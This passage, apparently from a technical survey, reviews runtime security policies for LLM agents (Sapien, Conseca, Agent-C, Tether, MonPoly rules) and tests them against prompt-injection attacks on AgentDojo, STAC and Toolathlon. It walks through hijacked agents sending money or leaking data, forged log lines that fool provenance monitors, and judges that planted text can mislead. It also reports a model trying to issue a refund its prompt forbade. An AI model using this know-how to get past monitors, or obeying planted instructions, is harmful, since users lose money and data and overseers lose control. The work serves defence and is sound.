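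Tether is clearly better on MonitoringBenchHonest, but the choice is closer on LinuxArena. With the policy supplied, Auto Mode missed 2 of 145 attacks but stopped 23 benign runs, compared with 69 for Tether. A team that can tolerate a small risk might prefer Auto Mode because it interrupts less often. The test also favours Tether because Tether's developers tuned the policy on these recordings and left out the attacks that a monitor could catch only by judging content.

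### What "in scope" leaves out

The main test includes only runs in which every command ran in the foreground and Tether could capture and model all of its effects. The researchers excluded recordings they couldn't replay, including some that depended on outside services and some in which the attack took effect only after the agent had finished. They also excluded runs that used background processes or databases. Tether's tracer stops when the main command ends, and its labels can't follow individual records through a database.

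Other runs need a judgement about content. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a program may add a malicious line to it without breaking any rule about where data may go. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena need this judgement. The detection rate is 100% partly because it excludes attacks that the policy cannot recognise. The researchers suggest pairing Tether with a trusted classifier for these cases, though any guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

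Tether can at least detect attempts to use background processes or databases, and refuse them or ask the user. By the researchers' count, this would intercept a further 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs. This stricter policy prohibits such operations whatever their purpose, so these interceptions don't count as detected attacks in the sense of the main test. The paper doesn't report how often the policy fires on benign activity. A developer whose application uses a database would probably soon turn it off.

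Tether also can't trace what a remote server does with the data it receives when the agent calls a tool there; it can observe only the request. Adam and colleagues propose analysing a tool's code before anyone uses it, to list everything the tool might read, write or send. The agent's software would compare this list with the user's policy before each call. Because the analysis has to cover every possible input, a tool that could write to any path would fail a rule limiting it to one folder. Tool developers would therefore add small sandboxes around such operations, and the analysis would check that none were missing. This approach needs the developers' cooperation and a way to confirm that the server runs the analysed code. So far the researchers have tried it on only one tool server.

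## Sapien and Agent-C: stating which sequences are allowed

Most of the sequence rules so far forbid specific actions and allow everything else. Run D, which hid private data in a web address, got past several of them because they covered only email. A policy can instead list the sequences of calls that the agent may make and refuse all others. If someone forgets to list a tool, users will complain that it is blocked, but the omission won't leak data. Cedar already works this way for single calls, refusing any that no `permit` matches.

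But the right list depends on the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `send_money` tool. If the user asks for a refund to the person who sent her money last week, the agent needs this tool. If she asks for a summary of her inbox, the agent should not send money at all. If a general assistant has a fixed list that includes `send_money`, every inbox summary is exposed to theft, but leaving the tool out makes refunds impossible. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about browser agents, because nobody can know the minimum permissions they need until the user states the task.

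### A new policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, proposed having a language model write a policy for each request and ordinary code enforce it. In their system, Conseca, the model receives the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as folder names and email addresses, but never the text of an email.

Conseca was tested on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. One email in the mailbox contained an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to another address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and none with a fixed policy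 that forbade every change.

Conseca's rules constrain one call at a time, which isn't enough for the refund. The policy writer can't name the recipient or the amount in advance, because both are in a transaction history the agent hasn't read yet. Sapien, a Google system whose authors include Tsai and Bagdasarian, adds a language that can refer to what the agent finds as it works.

### The policy language

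A Sapien policy is a regular expression over tool calls. The basic operators are:

```
read_inbox . send_email        # sequence: read, then send
read_inbox + read_calendar     # choice: one of the two
search_web*                    # repetition: any number of times
(read_inbox . send_email) || (read_calendar . book_room)
                               # interleaving: do both jobs
```

Interleaving lets the agent switch between the two jobs at any point, as long as it does each job's steps in order. It can book the room before it reads the inbox, but it can't send the email until it has read the inbox.

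A policy allows a call if the calls so far, plus this one, could still grow into a permitted sequence. If $L$ is the set of permitted sequences and $t$ is the trace so far, Sapien allows call $c$ when

$$\exists u:\; t\,c\,u \in L$$

where $u$ is any continuation, possibly empty.

A policy can require an argument to have a fixed value or satisfy a condition written as a Python function. It can also bind a call's result to a variable with `@` so that later conditions can use it. For example, `read_email@seen` stores the call's arguments and result as `seen`. When the call is repeated, the variable becomes a list, so a policy can let the agent read any number of emails and then forward an email only if the agent has read it.

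`defer` marks a part of the policy that Sapien will write later. If Ana tells her assistant to do what Ben's email asks, the first policy might be:

```
get_email(sender="ben@ourfirm.example")@mail . defer(bens_tasks)

def bens_tasks():
    return f"Do these tasks: {mail.result}"
```

The agent can fetch Ben's email and do nothing else. Once it has the email, it asks Sapien to fill the gap in the policy, and the policy writer turns Ben's requests into a further policy.

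Finally, a condition can ask a model a yes/no question through the `verify_with_ai` function. If Ana wants a summary of her notes sent to Alice, the question might be whether the draft faithfully summarises the notes. The model receives only the notes and the draft. An instruction planted in the notes could make it answer wrongly, but the email would still go to Alice because ordinary code checks the recipient.

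### The refund, call by call

A simplified policy for the refund could be:

```
list_transactions@past . send_money(
    recipient = PREDICATE(right_person),
    amount    = PREDICATE(right_amount))

def right_person(r):
    return r in [p.sender for p in last_week(past.result)]

def right_amount(a):
    return a in [p.amount for p in last_week(past.result)]
```

Here `last_week` selects the payments Ana received last week. Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton with three states: $q_0$ (nothing done), $q_1$ (history read) and $q_2$ (refund sent). Each arrow between states is labeled with a tool and its conditions.

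Suppose Ben sent Ana $40 last week. A month ago, Eve sent Ana one cent, with a message telling the agent to pay Eve $900 and email her the transaction history.

| Run | Proposed call | State before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | List transactions | $q_0$ | allow, store the result, move to $q_1$ |
| Correct | Send Ben $40 | $q_1$ | allow, move to $q_2$ |
| Hijacked | List transactions | $q_0$ | allow, store the result, move to $q_1$ |
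| Hijacked | Send Eve $900 | $q_1$ | **deny**: Eve sent nothing last week |
| Hijacked | Email the history to Eve | $q_1$ | **deny**: no arrow for email |
| Hijacked | Send Ben $40 | $q_1$ | allow, move to $q_2$ |
| Hijacked | Send Ben $40 again | $q_2$ | **deny**: no arrow leaves $q_2$ |

The policy doesn't mention email, and that is enough to block it.

Small changes would break this protection. If Eve had sent her cent last week, she would count as one of last week's senders, and the agent could pay her $40, because her name and Ben's amount would each pass their own check. In Sapien's published grammar, a condition receives only its own argument, so the policy writer would need another safeguard, perhaps refusing refunds whenever more than one person paid Ana that week. Sapien also changes state only when a call returns, so if a harness started two refunds to Ben at once, both would probably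 pass from $q_1$. Tiffany and colleagues describe an agent that makes one call at a time, which avoids this second problem.

Under some policies, the calls made so far don't determine which state the agent is in. Suppose the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and the policy allows one inbox search for each task, with any search words. The first search could belong to either task, so Sapien keeps both possibilities as *configurations* $(q, \rho)$, where $q$ is a state and $\rho$ holds the stored results. After the second search, the two configurations hold the same results but assign them to opposite tasks. When the agent forwards the Acme invoice, the condition on that call holds in only one configuration, and Sapien drops the other.

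### Back to the mail assistant

Policies for the mail assistant can be short. These are handwritten illustrations, not Sapien's output.

| Run | Ana's request | Policy in outline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: planted instruction, email to outsider | Summarise my inbox | Read the inbox | stops |
| C: email to client, nothing read | Send this message to Carla | Send one email to Carla's address | allows |
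| D: planted instruction, data in web address | Summarise my inbox | Read the inbox | stops |
| E: Carla's address is in the request | Answer Carla's question | Read the inbox, then send one email to that address | allows |
| E: the address is only in the inbox | Answer Carla's question | Read the inbox, then send one email to the address on Carla's message | allows |

In the last row, the policy has to recognise Carla's message. If it relies on the display name, Eve can get past it by calling herself Carla. In both versions of run E, the policy fixes who gets the email but hardly limits what it contains, so part of Ben's message could still end up in the reply to Carla. CaMeL's reader rule could catch that, and Tiffany and colleagues say such rules could complement Sapien's.

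### Asking whether any attack could work

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the agent, and asked whether the policy permits *any* sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. The usual test counts successful attacks on a running agent, so its result depends on the model's own resistance as well as the policy.

They trusted the policy writer when it worked from the user's request or from text no attacker could have touched. Everything else counted as hostile. The agent could propose any call, every yes/no check passed, and a deferred part based on an attacker's text allowed every tool. They then judged each case in up to four steps:

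1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack can't do without, the attack fails.
2. If the policy allows the attack sequence that AgentDojo supplies, the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise, Gemini 3.8 Flash receives the policy and the attacker's goal, and searches for a permitted sequence that works.
4. The researchers decide any remaining cases by hand.

The researchers used 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo. The second benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications with more than 600 tools. It has no attackers, so they wrote 212 attack goals that abuse the tools each task needs, such as changing a job candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback.

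The comparison system was an allowlist, in which a model reads the request and picks the tools the agent may use. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each kind of policy rules out. The Toolathlon columns cover 40 attacks on a random sample of 20 tasks.

| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, allowlist | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
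| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

Sapien ruled out 64.6% of all 212 Toolathlon attacks, and the allowlist ruled out 32.4%. The researchers tried the full set only with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With no policy, the rate is 0% by definition. These rates are not comparable with the attack success rates for Progent or FORGE, which are based on what a working model did when it met a planted instruction.

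AgentDojo is fairly easy for an allowlist, because its attacks often need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Toolathlon is a better test of finer policies, and Sapien roughly doubles the protection there. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from remembering earlier calls. The allowlist ignores arguments, whereas Conseca could already restrict them. A policy without memory that fixed each email's recipient might have blocked many of the same attacks. The allowlist's writer also had only one attempt, while Sapien's checked and corrected its draft.

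### The attacks that remain

On AgentDojo, 82.1% of the attacks that Sapien's policies allowed depended on meaning, which a fixed check can't judge. On Toolathlon, 84% did. In most of these cases, the attacker changed what the agent wrote in a file, a message or its final answer. In others, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document that an attacker could edit. One AgentDojo attack goal, which is only to make the agent output a certain sentence, accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark, and no tool monitor could stop it.

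Another 16.1% of the remaining AgentDojo attacks used tools that only read. Sapien often leaves these tools unrestricted so that the agent can explore, and one attacker's goal was only to make the agent visit a chosen web address. For data leaks, this category matters more than its size suggests, because a policy writer that classes `fetch_url` as harmless reading reopens the leak in run D.

In the rest, 1.8% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, the writer could have produced a tighter policy. On Toolathlon, the policy often named the right folder but not the exact file. On AgentDojo, one policy got a parameter's name wrong, which left the real parameter unrestricted. A simple comparison with the tool's documentation would have caught that error.

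Sapien also depends on narrow tools, because checking a call's arguments isn't enough to predict what an arbitrary program will do. On Toolathlon, the researchers therefore removed the Python tool for every agent and required Sapien to restrict terminal commands. Tether's tracing addresses the arbitrary programs that this setup excluded.

### What Sapien costs in completed tasks and time

Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no policy, depending on the model. On the Toolathlon sample, it completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for the agent with no policy. On the full set, Sapien came within 4% of that agent.

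Most of the lost tasks failed because the policy didn't match data that the policy writer hadn't seen. One policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", which the database listed as "London Luxury". In another task, the user asked to update a "standing order" for rent, and the yes/no check rejected the update because the bank had stored the order as a one-time payment.

The allowlist lost at most two tasks on AgentDojo, but overall it did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon. Its writer must either allow a tool for the whole task, with any arguments, or withhold it. In one task involving an emailed to-do list, the allowlist excluded `send_email` as too risky, and the task failed because the agent couldn't send the reply the list asked for. Sapien postponed the decision, then allowed an email only to the list's sender.

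Sapien adds considerable time to short jobs. An AgentDojo task took 66–144 seconds on average with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12–62 seconds without a policy. Toolathlon's longer tasks averaged 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without. Writing the policy took 148 of the 679 seconds, but the agent needed 19.9% fewer model calls on tasks that it completed both with and without Sapien, apparently because the policy also outlined the job.

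### Agent-C: what must come first

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which suits an agent with one fixed purpose, such as customer service. A developer writes the rules once. A typical rule makes a call depend on an earlier one. The rules don't list whole permitted sequences, and a tool that no rule mentions remains available. In the table, $P$ and $P'$ are tools, and each predicate can also restrict their arguments.

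| Predicate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `Before` | Whenever the agent calls $P$, it has already called $P'$ |
| `After` | Once the agent has called $P$, it calls $P'$ at some later point |
| `Seq` | The run contains a call to $P$ followed by a call to $P'$ |
| `Forall` | Every call to $P$ meets a condition |
| `Exists` | At least one call to $P$ meets a condition |

Agent-C translates each predicate into ordinary first-order logic, without the special time operators that Dogwood uses. `Before` becomes

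$$\forall t:\; (T_t = P \wedge \varphi_1) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t:\; T_{t'} = P' \wedge \varphi_2$$

where $T_t$ is the tool called at step $t$, $\varphi_1$ says which calls to $P$ the rule covers, and $\varphi_2$ relates the two calls. In shortened form, a shop's rule against showing an order to the wrong person is:

```
Before(
    get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
    f: find_user_id_by_email(email = .*),
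    state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f)
)
```

`output(f)` is the customer that the earlier lookup returned. `state(...)` reads a fact from the shop's records, so the rule can use information that isn't in the trace.

The mail assistant's rule fits the language as a forbidden sequence:

```
not Seq(read_inbox(), True, send_email(to = r), outside(r))
```

Here `outside` stands for a test on the address. The rule stops run B and wrongly stops run E, just as Invariant's arrow does.

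Agent-C's test resembles Sapien's. It allows a call if the run could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. For example, if a rule requires an agent to close a file it has opened, the agent can keep working because it could still close the file later. If it tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but it can't make the agent close the file.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

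Suppose a customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. With DynaGuard, which uses a second model to judge the agent against a policy in English, the agent fetched the order without checking who was asking. With Agent-C and an open-weight model, the steps are:

1. The model writes the name of a tool, `get_order_details`, and then its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model tries again.
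2. When the call is complete, Agent-C asks an SMT solver whether the trace could still satisfy the rules with this call added.
3. The solver finds that it couldn't, because no customer lookup has taken place. Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected choice.
4. The model writes a different call, such as `find_user_id_by_email`, which passes.

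If the retries run out, Agent-C inserts a call to a harmless tool, `emit_error`, with a message to the model describing what went wrong. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this method needs, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole response and sends the prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. In the table, "compliant" is the share of runs that broke no rule, and "completed" is the share that also finished the task.

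| Model and guard | Retail, compliant | Retail, completed | Airline, compliant | Airline, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
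| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5, no guard | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |

The 100% is expected from a monitor that refuses every call that breaks its rules. Higher completion is more surprising, but the measure favours Agent-C because an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it finishes by breaking a rule. AgentSpec also completed slightly more airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. All these models date from 2025.

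In 17 further retail cases, a dishonest customer tried to get something the policy forbids, such as a PayPal refund for an order paid by card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue that refund even though its prompt contained the rule against it. Across the 17 cases, the model completed 29.4% of the harmful goals without Agent-C and none with it. Because the attacker is the user, these tests don't measure how well Agent-C resists instructions planted in what the agent reads.

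### What happens after a refusal

When Sapien refuses a call, it tells the agent which argument failed which condition and includes the condition's source code, which helps an agent that made a mistake. On Toolathlon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, it refused 233 calls over 108 tasks, and the agent got past 84% of the refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, refusals were rare but harder to recover from. Only 17 of 54 refusals were followed by a call that the policy allowed, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. The refused call was usually the point of the task, such as a change to a payment, so the agent had no other way to complete it, and an explanation can't help when the policy is wrong.

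Showing the agent the condition might help an attacker, but the worst-case test already allowed for this because the searching model had the full policy.

With backtracking, Agent-C normally removes a rejected call from the model's own text and has the model write another, without explaining the rejection. Qwen3-8B completed more tasks this way than when Agent-C resent the whole prompt: 42.1% versus 36.5% of retail tasks, and 39.3% versus 36.7% of airline tasks. Backtracking also discarded about 18 tokens per model call on retail tasks, compared with 257 for resending the prompt. No experiment compares Agent-C's regenerated calls with Sapien's messages on the same tasks.

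Regeneration is risky when the rules list only what is forbidden. If the model is following a planted instruction and Agent-C rejects an email to Eve, the model may next try a web request that carries the same data, which no rule covers. A permitted-sequence policy would refuse that request too, unless it allowed web reading. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) combines a policy for each task with constrained generation. If the user asks to share a report with Alice for viewing only, the constraint excludes outputs that name another recipient, let Alice edit the report or create a public link, but it doesn't prescribe the steps.

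### A model that writes the rules for a model

Tiffany and colleagues argue that a model can write security rules even if it can't be trusted to obey them. The model that writes Sapien's policies receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker who controls an email or a web page can't reach it. It also has one well-defined translation task, while an agent might drift from its goal over dozens of steps.

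That is a good answer to prompt injection, but it depends on honest tool documentation, which Tiffany and colleagues assume. If an outside company wrote a tool's description, that description would go straight to the policy writer.

Isolation keeps the attacker away from the policy writer, but it does less to prevent ordinary mistakes. It also hides the facts that would have shown "London Luxury" to be the right hotel. In the experiments the same model wrote the policy and ran the agent, so it could misread the request in both roles. The results suggest that such mistakes made Sapien complete fewer tasks and lose some precision, but rarely made a policy far too permissive. Kamath and colleagues have similar but more limited evidence for Agent-C. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, its rules scored the same as the handwritten ones in ordinary tasks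 with Qwen3-8B. They report no such test with a dishonest customer.

A second check can catch some errors. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts policies, and a solver looks for a case in which they would break a fixed security property. The system deploys the policies only if the solver finds none. The check would catch a policy that lets untrusted text trigger an outgoing request, but not one that names the wrong hotel, because no general property covers that.

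The product closest to this research lacks the isolation. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google Cloud's agent platform now uses the Conseca design. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, however, there is no compiled policy, and a model judges each proposed call using the user's prompt, the conversation history and rules in plain English. This is easier to set up, and the judge can consider what has happened so far. But if the history includes text from an email, an instruction planted there can reach the judge. A fooled judge can then approve the whole call, whereas in Sapien it can waive only its own yes/no condition.

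### Vague requests and tasks written elsewhere

A policy can't be more precise than the request behind it. For "handle my inbox", Sapien permits every action that might reasonably count as handling it. If Ana says "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have written to her, the policy allows a reply to either, and one of them may be the attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version detect ambiguous requests and ask the user to clarify. *ClawGuard* (2026) has a model turn the task into simple lists of allowed sites, files and tools, and instructs it to send doubtful kinds of command to the user for approval.

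Delegated tasks are a problem here, as they are for FIDES and CaMeL, because the instructions are in text that the policy writer isn't supposed to read. Conseca couldn't predict what to allow for the task "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* leaves open how to change a policy safely once untrusted data has entered the context.

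Sapien's `defer` is a partial solution. It passes text to the policy writer only from a source that the user told the agent to follow, whereas Progent may propose a wider policy after any tool result. Tiffany and colleagues argue that by telling the agent to follow a document, the user has in effect made it part of her request. This is reasonable for a private to-do list that only Ana can edit. But if Ben's email quotes a message from Eve, the policy writer reads both and may write a policy that allows what Eve wants. For high-stakes actions, such as large transfers, Tiffany and colleagues rely on a person to approve the call separately after Sapien has allowed it.

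## Testing rules on recorded attacks: the AgentDojo and STAC replay study

A rule that requires approval before a large transfer is a sequence rule, because the approval has to come first. In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues tested five rules of this form on recordings of agents rather than live ones. They fed the recordings to MonPoly, a monitor that reads a log of events and reports each point that violates a formula about past events. Its formulas use the temporal logic behind Dogwood's time operators.

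Replaying recorded attacks takes little compute and allows rules to be compared on exactly the same calls. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second in under 15 MB of memory. But a recorded agent can't react when a rule refuses a call.

The main recordings are 6,803 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o with no defence. Of these, 6,680 included an attack and 123 were benign. The other large set is the 483 STAC chains, in which a model planned the early calls to look harmless.

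### How a tool call becomes an event

MonPoly needs typed events, so a script assigns each call a type based on keywords in the tool's name. There are five types of risky action, with one rule for each.

| Rule | Risky action | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | Destroying something | `delete`, `remove`, `cancel` |
| O2 | Turning off a protection | `disable`, `unlock`, `deactivate` |
| O3 | Moving money | `send_money`, `transfer`, `payment` |
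| O4 | Sending data out | `send_email`, `share`, `upload` |
| O5 | Changing a device or setting | `set_`, `update_`, `install` |

Every rule says that a risky action needs an earlier approval, so the monitor fires when

$$\mathit{risky}(a)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\mathrm{once}\;\mathit{approved}(a)$$

An approval is any call to a tool whose name contains a word such as "confirm", "approve" or "verify". Approvals have no time limit, and in these general rules one approval covers every later risky action in the run.

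The monitor fires on the attack in STAC's chain 0, where the log contains a single export with no approval. It misses the attack in chain 395, which has four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two produce no events, and the last two are recorded as an approval followed by a destructive action, so the monitor does not fire. But the agent made the `confirm_for_deletion` call itself, and nothing in the log shows that a person approved the deletion.

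Sorting tools by keyword also caused the script to mistake some ordinary calls for approvals. The list of approval keywords originally included "ack", short for "acknowledgement", which also appears in "slack". The script counted 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals, and each one stopped all rules from firing for the rest of its run. The researchers found this after measuring their first results. Correcting it, along with a similar fix for read-only tools, raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered benign firing from 31.7% to 29.3%. Other ways of sorting the tools give detection rates from 69.0% to 79.9% and benign firing rates from 26.0% to 43.9%, so the figures depend a fair amount on the keyword list.

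### What the five rules caught

The table counts a run as flagged if any of the five rules fires. R-Judge is a test set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

| Recordings | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, final harmful call | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
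| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The STAC figure is hard to interpret alone. STAC contains no benign runs, so a rule that fired on every call would score 100%. Three other monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 chains, which confirms that MonPoly evaluated the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. Most of the missed chains end in an action outside the five types, such as changing a calendar or a spam filter. Many of R-Judge's unsafe records involve bad advice or misinformation, which no rule about tool types could recognise.

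A more basic problem with the AgentDojo result is that none of its recordings contains an approval, so "once approved" is always false and the formula reduces to $\mathit{risky}(a)$. On this data, the sequence rules check only the type of the current call. A plain list of forbidden tools would have given the same verdicts without MonPoly. STAC has nearly the same problem, since only 6 of its 483 chains contain an approval-like call.

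Ordinary work uses the same types of tool as the attacks do, as the figures for AgentDojo's four task suites show.

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules catch nearly every attack because they fire on nearly everything.

Kekatos and colleagues also report that a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, which would leave time to intervene. This figure may be too high, because a run counts as flagged wherever the rule fires, and a legitimate payment or email in the user's own task may have triggered some of the early warnings.

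### How many alerts would be real

Suppose that one run in 1,000 is a successful attack and that the study's rates hold. The following is arithmetic from those rates, not a result in the study. A million runs would contain 1,000 attacks, of which the rules would flag 701, and 999,000 benign runs, of which they would flag 292,707. The share of alerts that are real is then

$$\frac{701}{701 + 292{,}707} \approx 0.24\%$$

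or about one alert in 419. The benign firing rate comes from only 123 runs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 22.0% to 37.8%. Across that interval, the share of real alerts would range from about 0.19% to 0.32%.

An alert raises the odds that a run is an attack by a factor of about 2.4, so its value depends mostly on how common attacks are. If one run in ten were an attack, 21% of alerts would be real. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules to pick out runs for human review, not to block calls. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, even human review would seem impractical, because a reviewer would read more than 400 harmless runs for each attack.

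### Two payments with the same three calls

A rule that uses more of the history can do better. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate this with two banking runs in which the agent calls the same tools in the same order.

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | The inbox contains a supplier's invoice | The inbox contains a planted instruction to "pay the March difference" |
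| `get_transactions` | The history lists the supplier's account as a past counterparty | The history is the same |
| `send_money` | The money goes to the supplier's account | The money goes to an account that appears only in the email |

As with the mail assistant's runs B and E, what separates them is where a value came from, here the account number. The payee rule therefore fires on a transfer to account $p$ only if the run hasn't already established $p$ as a known payee:

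$$\mathit{transfer}(p)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\mathrm{once}\;\mathit{known\_payee}(p)$$

An account counts as known if it appeared in a sender or recipient field earlier in the run. A similar rule for the workspace suite fires on an email if no earlier tool result lists the recipient in an address field. The next table compares each rule with the general rule it refines.

| Suite and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
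|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace: any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In banking, the payee rule interrupts five fewer benign runs out of 25 than the broader rule and misses about 53 more attacks out of 576. The broader rule may not have really caught some of those 53. If an attacker did harm without moving money, the broader rule could still be counted as catching the attack because it fired on the user's own payment.

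Twenty-five runs are too few for a firm conclusion, so the researchers pooled 700 benign banking runs from 28 sets of AgentDojo recordings. The payee rule did not flag 75 of the runs that the broader rule flagged, and it flagged no additional runs. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the runs on which the two rules disagree, gives $p = 5.3 \times 10^{-23}$.

That number is less impressive than it sounds, because the payee rule only adds a condition to the broader rule. It can never fire where the broader rule doesn't, so every disagreement had to go the same way. The recordings also repeat the same tasks with different models, so these aren't 700 independent trials. The size of the change is more informative. It was 10.7 percentage points in banking and, for the recipient rule, 2.7 points over 1,376 workspace runs.

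The benefit is also smaller when all five rules are on, because other rules still fire on many of the same benign runs. Replacing the general money and email conditions with the narrower ones lowers the share of benign runs that trigger an alert across the four suites from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection falls from 69.9% to 69.4%. Even with the payee rule alone, only about 0.29% of banking alerts would be real if one run in 1,000 were an attack, by the same calculation as before.

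### The recipient rule and the mail assistant

Working through the mail assistant's five runs by hand shows which cases the recipient rule can distinguish. The rule accepts any address that an earlier tool result lists in a field such as "from", "participants" or "shared with".

| Run | Recipient rule |
|---|---|
| A: read, reply to colleague | allows |
| B: planted instruction, outsider's address only in the text | stops |
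| B: planted instruction, outsider's address is the one the email came from | **misses** |
| C: email to client, nothing read | **wrongly stops** |
| D: planted instruction, data in web address | **misses** |
| E: read, reply to client who wrote | allows |

Unlike a rule about order or a list of internal addresses, this rule can allow run E without any change to the tools. But it wrongly stops run C because it looks for the address only in tool results, not in the user's request. An exception for addresses the user typed would fix that.

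The miss in run B is more serious. Anyone who emails the user appears in a "from" field, so an attacker can become a known contact just by sending an email. The payee rule has the same weakness, since it accepts people who have sent the user money as well as people the user has paid. Someone who once sent the user a cent would count as a known payee, like Eve in the refund example. A bank could accept only accounts that the user has paid before, but this would block a refund to a first-time customer.

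### Forging the history that a rule reads

A provenance rule depends on the log, and an attacker can write into parts of the log. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by taking each run that the provenance rules had flagged and adding one line that named the attacker. When the line resembled a directory entry, the payee rule accepted the attacker's account in 94.0% of 403 banking runs, and the recipient rule accepted the attacker's address in 99.0% of 203 workspace runs. Mentioning the attacker in ordinary prose had no effect. The test didn't use a language model, so the forged line only had to get past the monitor's parsing.

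An obvious repair is to accept values only from tool results. But the recipient rule already did that, and the forged line passed because it looked like a tool result. The researchers instead required the value to answer a lookup that the agent had actually made. In the notation used for Dogwood, with "previous" meaning the step immediately before, the condition is roughly

$$\mathit{known}(p) \iff \exists t:\; \mathrm{once}\big(\mathit{result}(t,p)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{previous}\;\mathit{lookup}(t)\big)$$

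where $t$ is the tool that the agent called. A forged entry that answers no call fails this test. The success rate of the forgery fell to zero in both suites, and the rules flagged exactly as many attacks and benign runs as before. AWS's lookup rule for bank transfers works in much the same way, because it accepts an account number only from a response that AgentCore recorded.

The repair doesn't cover an attacker who can also forge the lookup call or who controls the tool that answers it. It may also not stop a more ordinary attack, in which a planted email contains an imitation directory entry. The email reaches the agent inside the genuine answer to `read_inbox`, so the entry does answer a call that the agent made. To exclude it, the monitor would have to take addresses only from fields that the mail system fills in, and treat the body as plain text. Even then, the "from" field would contain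 the attacker's own address.

Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions that they couldn't test on the recordings. A trusted contact would have to predate the session, an approval would have to name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee would need explicit confirmation.

The original and repaired rules gave identical results on recordings without a forged line, so a developer who tested them only on ordinary prompt injections would have no reason to choose the safer one. Tests of a provenance rule need to include attacks on the monitor's records as well as on the model.

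### Why the recordings contain no approvals

Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone until it finishes. The user never gets a chance to approve a proposed action, so better parsing wouldn't recover the missing approvals.

STAC conversations have several user messages, and 39 of the 483 chains contain wording that clearly grants permission. Only three of those have it before the harmful call, where it could affect a decision. STAC is also difficult to use for approval rules because its attacker is the user. That user's approval would provide no protection, so the rule would need approval from someone else.

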